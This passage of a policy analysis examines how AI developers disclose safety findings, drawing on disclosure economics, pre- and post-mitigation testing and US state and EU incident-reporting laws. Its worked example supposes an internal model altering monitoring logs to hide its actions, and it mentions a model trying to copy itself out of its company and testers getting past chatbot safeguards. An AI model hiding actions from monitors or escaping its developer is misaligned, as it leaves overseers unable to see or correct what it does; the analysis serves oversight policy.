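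GAO could not help the committee before the model's release. Its investigators used products that anyone could buy, and they would need the developer's permission or a new law to examine an unreleased model. GAO tested the chatbots in spring, dated its report 16 October, and made it public on 18 November. It generally lets the member who requested a report hold it for up to 30 days, which may explain most of the delay after 16 October. Walsh said GAO had a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish the work.

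GAO would be much more useful a few months later, when it could test whether the released model can do what CAISI predicted, and so tell the committee which office to trust next time. None of the other rules includes such a check.

### Competing assessments and Team B

In a competing assessment, each side writes out its whole argument, whereas recorded dissent usually gives the losing side a few lines. The best-known American attempt was in 1976, after a board of outside advisers to the President complained that the CIA was underrating the Soviet Union. George H. W. Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, let three panels of outside experts see the agencies' secret evidence and write their own assessments. The panels became known as Team B, and the regular estimators as Team A.

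Two of the panels examined Soviet air defences and missile accuracy. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet aims. It argued that the agencies had counted weapons but neglected intentions, and that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. Its conclusions reached the newspapers within weeks.

A subcommittee of the Senate Intelligence Committee reported on the exercise in February 1978. The senators approved of competing analysis in principle but criticized how the advisers and the CIA had set up the exercise. The members of the panel on Soviet aims all came from one school of thought, so its conclusion was largely settled before it began, and the leaks had further reduced the value of the work. Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Malcolm Wallop wrote separately in support of Team B, while Gary Hart thought its supporters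 had used it to promote an alarming view of the Soviet Union.

Some of Team B's own predictions were wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the real number. When it found no evidence that the Soviets had a new way of detecting submarines, it suggested that they might have deployed one without anyone noticing. The estimators behind the missile gap had made the same kind of mistake, and Team B made it despite having access to all the secret evidence.

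The verdict suggests that a committee setting up a competition over the AI model should not let the security agency alone choose the second team, because it would probably choose people who already thought the test was too easy. A better design would let CAISI and the agency each name half of both teams, and would require both teams to state beforehand what result would change their minds. The AI model also suits a competition better than Soviet aims did, because the teams can run it again. But the 1976 exercise took months, and in the time before release, two teams could do little more than argue over the tests CAISI had already run.

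### Who should review what

Sending the assessment directly to the committee with the objections attached seems the best rule for this case. The committee gets both offices' views with almost three weeks left, and neither office has a veto. If the agencies have more time, such as when they assess a whole class of models rather than one approaching release, coordination would probably produce a better document because they would have to examine each other's evidence.

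The White House should still clear policy advice, but not findings. The President is entitled to one answer from his officials on whether the government should try to delay the release, because that is a question of policy. Whether the model broke into the practice network, and how closely that network resembled a real one, are questions of fact. GAO made the same distinction in the Medicare case. It will sometimes be hard to apply, since a word like "dangerous" combines fact and policy. CAISI could reduce the problem by reporting what it tested, what happened and how sure it is, and leaving the recommendation to others.

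### Proposals to put CAISI into law

Congress has been considering bills that would establish CAISI in law. One of them, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in late June, would codify CAISI's current functions and raise its funding to $20 million, Transformer reported. A House procedural rule prevented the bill's supporters from authorising more. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST.

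A broader draft, the Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license and oversee private auditors. Developers would be required to have an auditor but not to follow its advice. As of July, the two representatives had not introduced the bill, largely because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state laws. Some legislators have discussed moving CAISI to another department because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with warning people about a product.

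A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish and perhaps help it recruit, but it would not by itself bring assessments to Congress. Transformer's account of the two bills mentions no duty to deliver them, so legislators would have to add one, with a deadline for comments and a requirement to attach those comments to the assessments. They could also exempt CAISI's testimony from clearance, as they did for financial regulators. CAISI would still depend on developers' consent unless Congress also required them to submit their models. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced in July, would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Lau and colleagues.

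*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised an early hearing on AI safety and is considering a requirement for more rigorous testing. The President could veto a bill that binds his own officials, so it would probably need support from Republicans such as Rounds.

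The British AI Security Institute shows how much a testing body can do without legal powers. Like CAISI, it cannot regulate developers, but it has more than three times CAISI's staff and a much larger budget. It is also close to the centre of government. Its chief technology officer is the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 it appointed an interim director who had worked at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. This is some evidence that CAISI would benefit from being closer to the White House.

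Some of the British institute's findings have become public even though it is close to the Prime Minister. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have found some that nobody was free to mention. But the companies wrote those documents, so even the British findings in them reached the public through the developers whose models the institute had tested.

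## Why do companies disclose selectively, and what can a regulator infer from silence?

Companies choose which of their findings go into the documents that regulators read, and they gain more from publishing good results than bad ones. A regulator could treat every result missing from a report as a bad one. In theory this can make companies disclose almost everything, but only if the regulator knows that the company has the missing result.

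### Why silence can mean the worst grade

Suppose every AI model has a safety grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and all five grades are equally likely. Each developer knows its model's grade and can prove it. It may publish the grade or stay silent, but it can't lie. If it stays silent, the regulator assigns its model the average of all the unpublished grades.

If every developer stayed silent, the regulator would value each model at 3, so developers with a 4 or a 5 would do better by publishing. The developers still silent would then have grades of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so those with a 3 would publish too. The average would fall to 1.5, and those with a 2 would publish. Only developers with a 1 would stay silent, so the regulator would read silence as a 1.

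Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, concluded that buyers expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, studied a single seller who will never deal with the buyer again and so has the strongest reason to mislead. He found that even this seller discloses everything if buyers reason correctly.

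The argument also applies to vague statements. In Grossman's example, a seller who says a box holds at least six apples must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. By the same logic, a regulator who hears only that a model is "below the danger threshold" should assume the model is just below it.

Where unravelling works, a law against lying is enough, and a law requiring disclosure is unnecessary. But Grossman assumed that buyers can easily check a statement and that they know the seller has the information. He contrasted the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with a doctor's claim to be the world's best at treating ulcers. Many claims about AI safety are closer to the doctor's, which is hard to check.

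### When the company may not have the evidence

Managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers an explanation. In its model, investors can't be sure that a silent manager knows anything, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

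In the example with five grades, suppose each developer has evidence of its model's grade only half the time, and the regulator can't tell which developers have it. A developer without evidence has to stay silent, and its model's grade is 3 on average. Suppose also that developers who know their model's grade is 1 or 2 choose to stay silent.

| Who is silent | Share of all developers | Average grade | Share × grade |
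|---|---|---|---|
| Developers without evidence | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Developers who know they have a 1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Developers who know they have a 2 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.7 | | 1.8 |

Silence is therefore worth 1.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.57. A developer with a 2 would lose by publishing, and one with a 3 would lose by staying silent, so nobody has a reason to change. No other split is stable. If only developers with a 1 stayed silent, silence would be worth 2.67, and those with a 2 would stay silent too. If developers with a 1, 2 or 3 all stayed silent, silence would be worth 2.63, and those with a 3 would do better to publish.

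In this example, silence is only a mildly bad sign. About 29 per cent of the silent developers (0.2 out of 0.7) are hiding a poor grade, and the rest have nothing to report. Assuming that every silent developer has a grade of 1 would be unfair to most of them, but assuming an average grade would be too generous to the group as a whole.

The regulator can learn more by finding out who has run the test. If 90 per cent of developers had evidence, and only those with a 1 withheld it, the regulator would estimate a silent developer's result at about 1.71 on average, and 64 per cent of silent developers would be hiding a result. If every developer had to state truthfully whether it had run the test, silence about the result from one that had would mean a 1, as in the first example. Asking "Did you run this test?" may therefore be nearly as useful as asking for the result, and a company can answer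 without revealing a trade secret.

A duty to report results can also discourage testing. When disclosure is voluntary, silence is worth 2.57, which is what a developer gets if it doesn't test. A developer that tests can expect 3.43, because it can publish a score of 3, 4 or 5 and stay silent about a 1 or 2. If the law makes developers publish every result they have, silence means that the developer didn't test, and it is worth 3. Testing is also worth 3 on average, so a developer gains nothing by paying for a test. A rule that requires reporting should therefore also require testing.

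### Are people suspicious enough?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested a simple version of this game in the laboratory. One player, the sender, had private information and could show it to another, the receiver, or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as they would in Dye's model, even though unravelling predicts that nearly all of them should disclose. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback about what senders had withheld.

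A player in a laboratory experiment can learn the truth within a minute, but regulators rarely get that kind of feedback. They may learn what a company left out only after an accident or a leak, or never. Professional regulators are presumably more wary than the players, but they have fewer chances to find out whether they are wary enough.

### Choosing the best of many results

So far we have assumed that the developer has one result to publish or hide. Real developers run many tests, and they can publish only the best results without leaving obvious gaps in the report.

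Suppose a developer tests whether a model refuses to help with an attack, and reports only the best of five independent runs. A model that fails half its runs has a 1 in 32 chance of failing all five, so it passes at least once 97 per cent of the time. A much safer model that fails only one run in ten will almost always pass at least once. If a regulator initially thinks the developer's model is equally likely to be either of these, learning that the best run was a pass should raise the chance that it is the safer one from 50 to about 51 per cent. If the developer reported all five runs and all were passes, that chance should rise to 95 per cent.

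*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested how people handle this kind of choice. In the experiment, 414 students at two New York universities played as senders and receivers. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability and drew balls from it, each marked A, B, C or D. The letter A was on 45 per cent of the balls in the red urn and 10 per cent of those in the yellow urn. The sender saw the urn's colour and all the balls drawn, and could show the receiver some of them. The receiver then guessed how likely the urn was to be red. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and receivers earned more on average for accurate ones.

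The sender could show one ball in some sessions and three in others, from a pool of up to 50. If the sender drew only one ball and it is an A, the red urn is 82 per cent likely. If the sender picked the A as the best of ten balls, the probability drops to 60 per cent. For the best of 50, it is barely above 50 per cent, because even the yellow urn almost always produces an A in 50 draws.

Senders with a single ball showed it 66 per cent of the time, although the theory predicted at least 78 per cent. With ten or 50 balls to choose from, they always showed one, usually a good one. On a scale where an A counts as 4 and a D (or no ball) as 1, the average rose from 2.31 with one ball to 3.63 with ten.

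Receivers became more sceptical when the sender had more balls to choose from, but not sceptical enough. Their mistakes about selected evidence were about as large as their mistakes about missing evidence, but selection was far more common, so it distorted their guesses more overall. A minority of senders behaved better than the theory predicted, consistently declining to show their best balls when the urn was yellow.

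Selection doesn't always make a report less informative. The table shows how closely Farina and colleagues predict a receiver's guess will follow the urn's true colour if senders always show their best balls and receivers allow for it. A value of 1 means the receiver always learns the colour, and 0 means the balls provide no information about it.

| Balls shown | From a pool of the same size | From a pool of 10 | From a pool of 50 |
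|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.24 |

The best three of ten balls are more informative than three random ones. The red urn yields at least three As in ten draws about 90 per cent of the time, and the yellow urn only about 7 per cent, so three As are strong evidence that the balls came from the red urn. If the best three are chosen from 50 draws instead, three As are weak evidence, because the yellow urn also yields at least that many about 89 per cent of the time.

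Requiring senders to fill every available place would have changed almost nothing with the larger pools, because senders were already filling nearly all of them. A law that requires a developer to publish "results of safety testing" could fail in the same way. It would need to make the developer state how many tests it ran, and preferably how it chose which ones to report. Even then, a regulator would only be in the same position as the receivers in the experiment, who knew the size of the pool and were still too optimistic.

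### What developers can choose

A developer can make a model look safer through any of six choices, often without leaving out anything a reader would notice. The examples are invented.

- **The version tested.** The report covers a version from March, but the company releases one from June that has had further training.
- **How hard testers tried.** A model can carry out a dangerous task in one attempt out of 20. A tester who tries once has a 5 per cent chance of finding this out, and one who tries 50 times has a 92 per cent chance.
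- **Pre-mitigation or post-mitigation results.** The company reports that the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, but not whether it knows how.
- **What to redact.** The published report keeps the reassuring conclusion and blacks out the score behind it.
- **Which regulator to tell.** One government's testing institute receives the full results, and another country's regulator receives a summary.
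- **When to report.** The company sends an alarming result a month after release, when customers already depend on the model.

Some of these choices have innocent explanations. For example, the tested version is often slightly out of date because developers keep improving a model until shortly before release. The second choice is particularly hard for outsiders to judge, because a report that testers "found no dangerous capability" reads the same whether they spent an afternoon or two months looking. A developer that wants to show its model lacks dangerous capabilities has a reason to run few tests, whereas the usual worry is that a developer will run many and pick the best results to show its model is well behaved.

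### Why a regulator needs results from before and after safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that either kind of result can mislead by itself. The authors work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They distinguish four combinations:

| Before safeguards | After safeguards | What this suggests |
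|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Refuses dangerous requests | Release is probably safe, even if anyone can download the model |
| No dangerous capability found | Often complies | Release may be safe, but the safeguards need work before the next model |
| Dangerous capability found | Refuses | Release through a controlled service may be safe if the company guards against theft and tampering |
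| Dangerous capability found | Often complies | The company should not release the model in any form yet |

A regulator who knows only that a model refuses can't tell the first row from the third. The difference matters because people can get around refusals by rewording requests, retraining the model or stealing it. GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of all four chatbots they tested. If the regulator instead knows only that a model is dangerous without safeguards, the third and fourth rows are indistinguishable.

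To illustrate the argument, Bowen and colleagues tested four models in use in early 2025. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's dangerous knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough for the models to answer. They then had a model rewrite the questions as realistic dangerous requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe.

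OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 per cent of the multiple-choice knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused about as often as o1 but answered only 55 and 45 per cent of the questions correctly. Reporting only knowledge scores would have hidden the difference between GPT-4o and o1, and reporting only refusals the difference between o1 and the two lower-scoring models.

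The test was small, and its implications depend on where a regulator sets the limits. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) describe as arbitrary their own limits of 60 per cent for knowledge and 20 per cent for compliance. If the limit for knowledge were 80 per cent, all four models might be suitable for release. GPT-4o's weak refusals would then mainly be a reason for concern about its successors.

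One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, so if a model can't help anyone make a weapon, it hardly matters whether it refuses. FAR.AI's researchers reply that regulators also have to plan for later models and for safeguard failures. This is a stronger reason to disclose pre-mitigation results than a harmless model's refusal rates. Without pre-mitigation results, a regulator doesn't know how bad a safeguard failure would be, while the refusal rates would mostly help it predict how later models will behave.

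Another objection is that a developer may have to build a version of its model that never refuses requests just for testing, and that version could be stolen. The researchers accept this and recommend restricting access to that version. They also acknowledge that their proposal mainly concerns misuse by people, and that capability tests may reveal little about a model that behaves deceptively.

An experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* suggests why a regulator might not notice that some findings are missing. Senders could disclose two attributes instead of one. They expected receivers to become more suspicious of the second attribute if they disclosed only the first, so they disclosed more unfavourable information. But the receivers did not become more suspicious. A regulator who receives a detailed set of refusal rates may likewise fail to ask why there are no pre-mitigation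 results.

### Good reasons to withhold, and how to check them

A developer that leaves something out may be protecting a trade secret. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) develops a theory of selective disclosure in which proprietary information is anything whose disclosure could alter a firm's future earnings. The details of how a developer trains or tests its models can easily qualify. A company may withhold even good safety results if publishing them would help a competitor more than it would reassure the public, so silence is weaker evidence of a bad result when disclosure would reduce the company's earnings.

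A competitor can't read a confidential report to a regulator unless somebody leaks it or the law makes it public. Trade secrecy is therefore usually a poor reason to keep a result from the regulator, though it is a good reason to redact a public document. A company that gives the regulator the full text has shown that it wants to withhold the redacted parts only from the public.

Some test results contain dangerous details, such as the steps by which a model helped design a pathogen. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies send full methods and results to a trusted government body, such as an AI safety institute, which would then write a public summary. At a minimum, they want companies to state publicly whether a model crossed a set danger threshold. An attacker would learn very little from a yes or no, so a company that withholds that answer should have to explain why.

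Unfinished analysis is harder to judge as a reason for silence, because early results are often wrong and a regulator who received all of them would waste time on false alarms. The company can still disclose that the test exists, what remains to be done and when it expects to finish. Medical researchers register their trials in advance partly to make this kind of information public. The regulator can then compare how long the company takes to report good and bad results. If reassuring findings are ready in a week and alarming ones always need another three months, unfinished analysis is probably not the reason for the delay.

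The same comparison works for omissions. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests and leaves three out of its public report, saying it wanted to protect its testing methods. An inspector then finds that those three are the only ones with alarming results. If the methods were equally sensitive in all 20 tests, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 1,140. The pattern would be much less suspicious if the company had said it was withholding dangerous detail, because a test in which the model helped design a weapon produces more of that detail than one in which the model failed. In that case, the regulator should check whether the company withheld only the detail or also the conclusion.

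*No news is good news*, a theoretical study of companies that risk lawsuits if they hide bad news, concludes that this risk may make the market less sceptical of silence. Penalties have a similar effect in the five-grade example. Suppose a penalty persuades half of the developers hiding a 1 or a 2 to publish. The average expected grade of silent developers then rises from 2.57 to 2.75, because a larger share of them have no evidence. Developers that keep hiding their results benefit too, so a regulator that trusts silence more because of penalties should still inspect some silent companies.

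## What must AI developers report, to whom and how soon?

A company that keeps a finding from a regulator breaks the law only if it had a duty to report that finding. Most such duties for AI developers are new. California's began in January 2026, New York's begin on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will start phasing in its own on the same date. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

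### Four sets of rules

The three state laws share most of their wording. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. She thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the RAISE Act into line with California's act, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) contains the amended text.

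Illinois' governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a critical safety incident the same way as the other two acts and adds a yearly outside audit.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety and security chapter was written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), sets deadlines for these reports. A company that does not sign the code may show by other means that it complies with the Act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

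| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Not yet in force; starts 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force; registration starts 1 January 2027, audits in 2028 | In force and enforceable; signing the code is optional |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if the model is at least partly in New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
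| What triggers a report | A critical safety incident | The same | The same | A serious incident |
| Who receives it | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Does internal deployment count? | Yes, and large developers also send periodic risk summaries | The same | The same | Unclear unless the model is also on the market |
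| What the company may redact | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details in published documents | The same | The same, including in audit reports | Sensitive details in public summaries, but the AI Office gets the full Model Report |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

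Only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face state penalties for failing to report. Smaller developers of frontier models must report incidents too, but none of the three acts sets a civil penalty if they don't. The state penalties are also small for the biggest companies. A developer with $10 billion in worldwide revenue could be fined up to $300 million in Europe, but at most $1 million per violation in California.

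Illinois' requirement to report incidents probably takes effect on 1 January 2027, the date given in Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by a government technology supplier. The list of duties in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could be read as starting a year later. The earlier date fits the act's wording better, because the act delays the published safety framework and the audits until 2028 but sets no date in its section on incidents.

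A report to Cal OES needs only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to. Signatories of the European code must also explain the chain of events, the harm, the root cause and their response, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. New York may move closer to the European approach, because its act lets the new office consider requiring more information after an incident.

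Developers may hesitate to report quickly if they fear that officials will use the report against them. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, though the law firm adds that this is untested in practice. California's and New York's acts contain no such assurance. In Illinois, one of the two recipients of the reports is the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for the penalty.

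The state definition also leaves out some events that a regulator would want to know about. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, the developer does not have to report the theft to any of the three states unless it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. Signatories of the European code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach of this kind. They have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

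### One finding under each law

Suppose a large developer uses an unreleased model to write its own software. On 1 March 2027 an alert shows that some of the model's actions are missing from the monitoring logs. By 4 March, engineers have good evidence that the model altered the logs to hide those actions. Internal reviewers reach the same conclusion on 25 March. No one has been hurt, and nobody outside the company has used the model.

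The state acts list four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. The other covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The model was doing ordinary work, so the exception for evaluations does not apply. It would apply if the engineers had designed a test to see whether the model would alter its logs. The case would be less clear if the model unexpectedly altered its logs during a test of programming skill, but the wording favours reporting, because nobody designed that test to produce deception.

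It is much less clear whether the finding demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The acts define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could contribute to such harm by evading its developer's control, but the risk of that harm must still be foreseeable. None of the acts specifies how large an increase in risk must be to count as material, or what baseline to measure it against.

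The company could argue that hiding a few failed software tests does not make a model more likely to cause mass deaths. A regulator could answer that the company was relying on the monitoring to catch everything else the model might do. This answer is stronger if the model can reach the internet or helps to train its successors, and weaker if it works on one minor program in a sealed system. But the company first decides whether to report the finding, and a regulator who never hears about it cannot make this argument.

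If the company accepts that this is a critical safety incident, its deadline depends on when the clock started:

| State | Deadline counted from 4 March | Deadline counted from 25 March |
|---|---|---|
| California | 19 March | 9 April |
| New York | 7 March | 28 March |
| Illinois | 7 March | Not available |

California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, but the law does not define discovery. In Illinois, it runs from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer could not wait for its review to finish. New York's text includes both a reasonable belief and a formal determination, joined by "or". The earlier date probably applies, because the reasonable-belief wording would have little effect if a company could always wait for its own determination.

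New York's act also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If all the staff and computers involved are elsewhere, the company may not have to report to New York.

The table shows who must hear about the finding.

| Possible recipient | Must the company tell them? |
|---|---|
| Cal OES, the New York office, and the Illinois agency and Attorney General | Yes, if it is a critical safety incident |
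| Police or a public safety agency | Only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and then within 24 hours |
| The EU AI Office | Probably not, unless the model is also on the European market |
| CAISI or another federal agency | No |
| State legislators or Congress | No |
| The public | No, while the model stays inside the company |

The company doesn't have to tell the public anything at this stage because the state acts require transparency reports only at deployment, which means making a model available to a third party. Giving an outside tester access for evaluation doesn't count. If the company later releases the model, it might mention the altered logs in the risk summary it must then publish.

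A company that decides the finding is not an incident could still mention it in its summary on internal use, which is normally due every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and tell Cal OES in writing, but in New York the state's office has to agree to the change. None of the acts specifies what a summary must contain, and smaller developers do not have to send one.

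In Europe, the finding is unlikely to count as a serious incident. The AI Act defines those by their harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, and the code's cybersecurity category would probably apply only if the model had also broken into a system or copied itself elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the act covers this model, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that has depended on a model for its daily work for a year might have gone beyond those uses.

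If the same model were on sale in Europe, the code's signatories would have to report more. Their Model Report must describe how they have used the model, including to develop and evaluate other models. They must also update the report when an event, such as a near miss, seriously undermines their argument that the risks are acceptable. If that argument relied on monitoring, a model hiding its actions from its monitors would be a good reason for an update.

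### What a periodic private report should contain

The state acts don't specify what the summaries must contain, so a developer could send Cal OES a single paragraph stating that it assessed internal use and found its controls adequate. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes more useful disclosures about models that do privileged work inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems. The proposal includes models that customers can also use, because a public model may have much more access and freedom inside the company that made it.

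They group the information into four categories, each with its own risks:

| Category | Examples of what to report | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the internal model differs from public ones, its scores on tests of AI research skills, and the share of computing it uses | Research strategy, which could also push rivals to speed up |
| Usage | What tasks it does and how long it works without human steering | Valuable working methods, or practices that would attract criticism |
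| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors it and has tried to defeat its own monitoring | Weaknesses that an attacker or the model itself could exploit |
| Governance | Who has access, which uses are prohibited and how the company responds to worrying behaviour | Poor internal controls |

Charnock and colleagues believe that developers can manage most of these risks by publishing a general summary and sending the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. For example, a company could immediately tell a regulator which model family an internal model belongs to, and tell the public after a short delay. It could also report its computing use in relative terms, which would reveal a sudden shift towards internal work without disclosing how many chips it has. But confidentiality can't entirely remove the risk to a company's reputation, because the report may still alarm the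 regulator.

A duty to report on internal use can discourage companies from looking closely at their own practices, just as a duty to report test results can discourage testing. A developer may also point to a competitor's weaker controls as proof that its own are good enough.

For companies that cannot answer everything, Charnock and colleagues give priority to four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
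- How do the internal model's capabilities differ from those of public models?
- What safety measures apply to the internal model?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Cal OES would learn much more about the model in the example from these answers. Officials might find out that it is far better at hacking than any public model, that the company relies on logs to monitor it, and that human experts review only one in ten changes to the training code. They would then have good reason to ask whether the logs are reliable.

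None of the four questions covers whether the model has already evaded its monitoring. Charnock and colleagues think recent incidents, such as a model's attempt to copy itself out of the company, are worth disclosing, but they leave them off the priority list. A regulator could also ask for every confirmed case in which a model evaded its controls, whether or not the company considers it a critical safety incident. The company could then no longer omit a case by deciding that the risk had not materially increased.

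Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies report every 90 days or whenever their use of internal models changes significantly, whichever comes first. If the company in the example last reported on 15 January, its next report would be due by 15 April, six weeks after the engineers had their evidence. Charnock and colleagues also discuss a proposal to require an update whenever something invalidates the company's existing safety case, its written argument that the model is safe enough to use. Under that rule, the company would probably have to report in March, but only if it recognised that its own argument had failed. A fixed date is easier to enforce, so a regulator should require both.

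A separate report also covers more than a section in a system card does. Developers publish a system card when they release a model. The card may explain how the developer used internal models to build the new one, but leave out internal work unrelated to that release.

Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders will find it hard to verify any of this without access to the models. But they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because their published safety frameworks create a record that regulators can later use against them. That seems too optimistic. The record might deter a company from making false statements, but a company can leave out a finding without contradicting its framework, and the record then helps only if someone discovers the omission.

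### Who sees a report after the regulator

An incident report reaches other officials mainly if the office that receives it chooses to pass it on.

| State | Who may receive an incident report | May the office share internal-use summaries? | First yearly report to legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies | The act gives no express permission | 2027 |
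| New York | "Other governmental entities" | Yes, on the same terms as incident reports | 2028 |
| Illinois | The General Assembly, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies | The act gives no express permission | 2029 |

New York's office has the most freedom over what it can share. It may pass on a summary about internal use, and it must consider sending reports and summaries to the state's Attorney General. But the act does not define the "governmental entities" it can share with, so it is unclear whether a legislative committee is one. California and Illinois list legislators as recipients, but only of incident reports. Both states limit access to reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know.

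Officials in Illinois and California must weigh the same risks to trade secrets and security before sharing an incident report. New York officials may consider those risks but do not have to. All three states exempt the reports from public records requests. New York's exemption continues to apply after the office sends a report to another agency, so a journalist could not obtain the report through a records request to that agency.

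In the EU, a provider may have to report a serious incident to national authorities as well as to the AI Office. The AI Act requires those who receive such information to protect trade secrets.

State legislators are guaranteed only the anonymized yearly reports. If the company reports its altered logs in March 2027, legislators in California and New York should see the case counted ten months later, in January 2028. Illinois legislators may have to wait until January 2029. Because so few companies train frontier models, the offices may have to leave out much detail to stop readers from guessing which company was involved.

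New York's report must go to the majority and minority leaders of both chambers and the senior members from each party on two technology committees. The New York and Illinois reports must also include any changes the office recommends to the law and other information it considers relevant to frontier model safety, so officials can point out important events that the definition of an incident leaves out. California's incident report doesn't have to include either, but the state's Department of Technology must separately advise the Legislature each year on whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

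California could also stop receiving incident reports from some developers. Its act lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, even if that rule doesn't require a report to California. Cal OES would then have less information for the Legislature. New York's act has a similar provision but requires developers to send the state a copy of every report to federal authorities. Illinois requires no copies, but it accepts a federal rule only if the rule also requires outside audits. These provisions will matter only if the federal government adopts a rule that meets the states' conditions.

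### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who also drafted the Great American AI Act, have proposed such a rule. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that they and four colleagues introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and that the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan listed no further action as of 9 September. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

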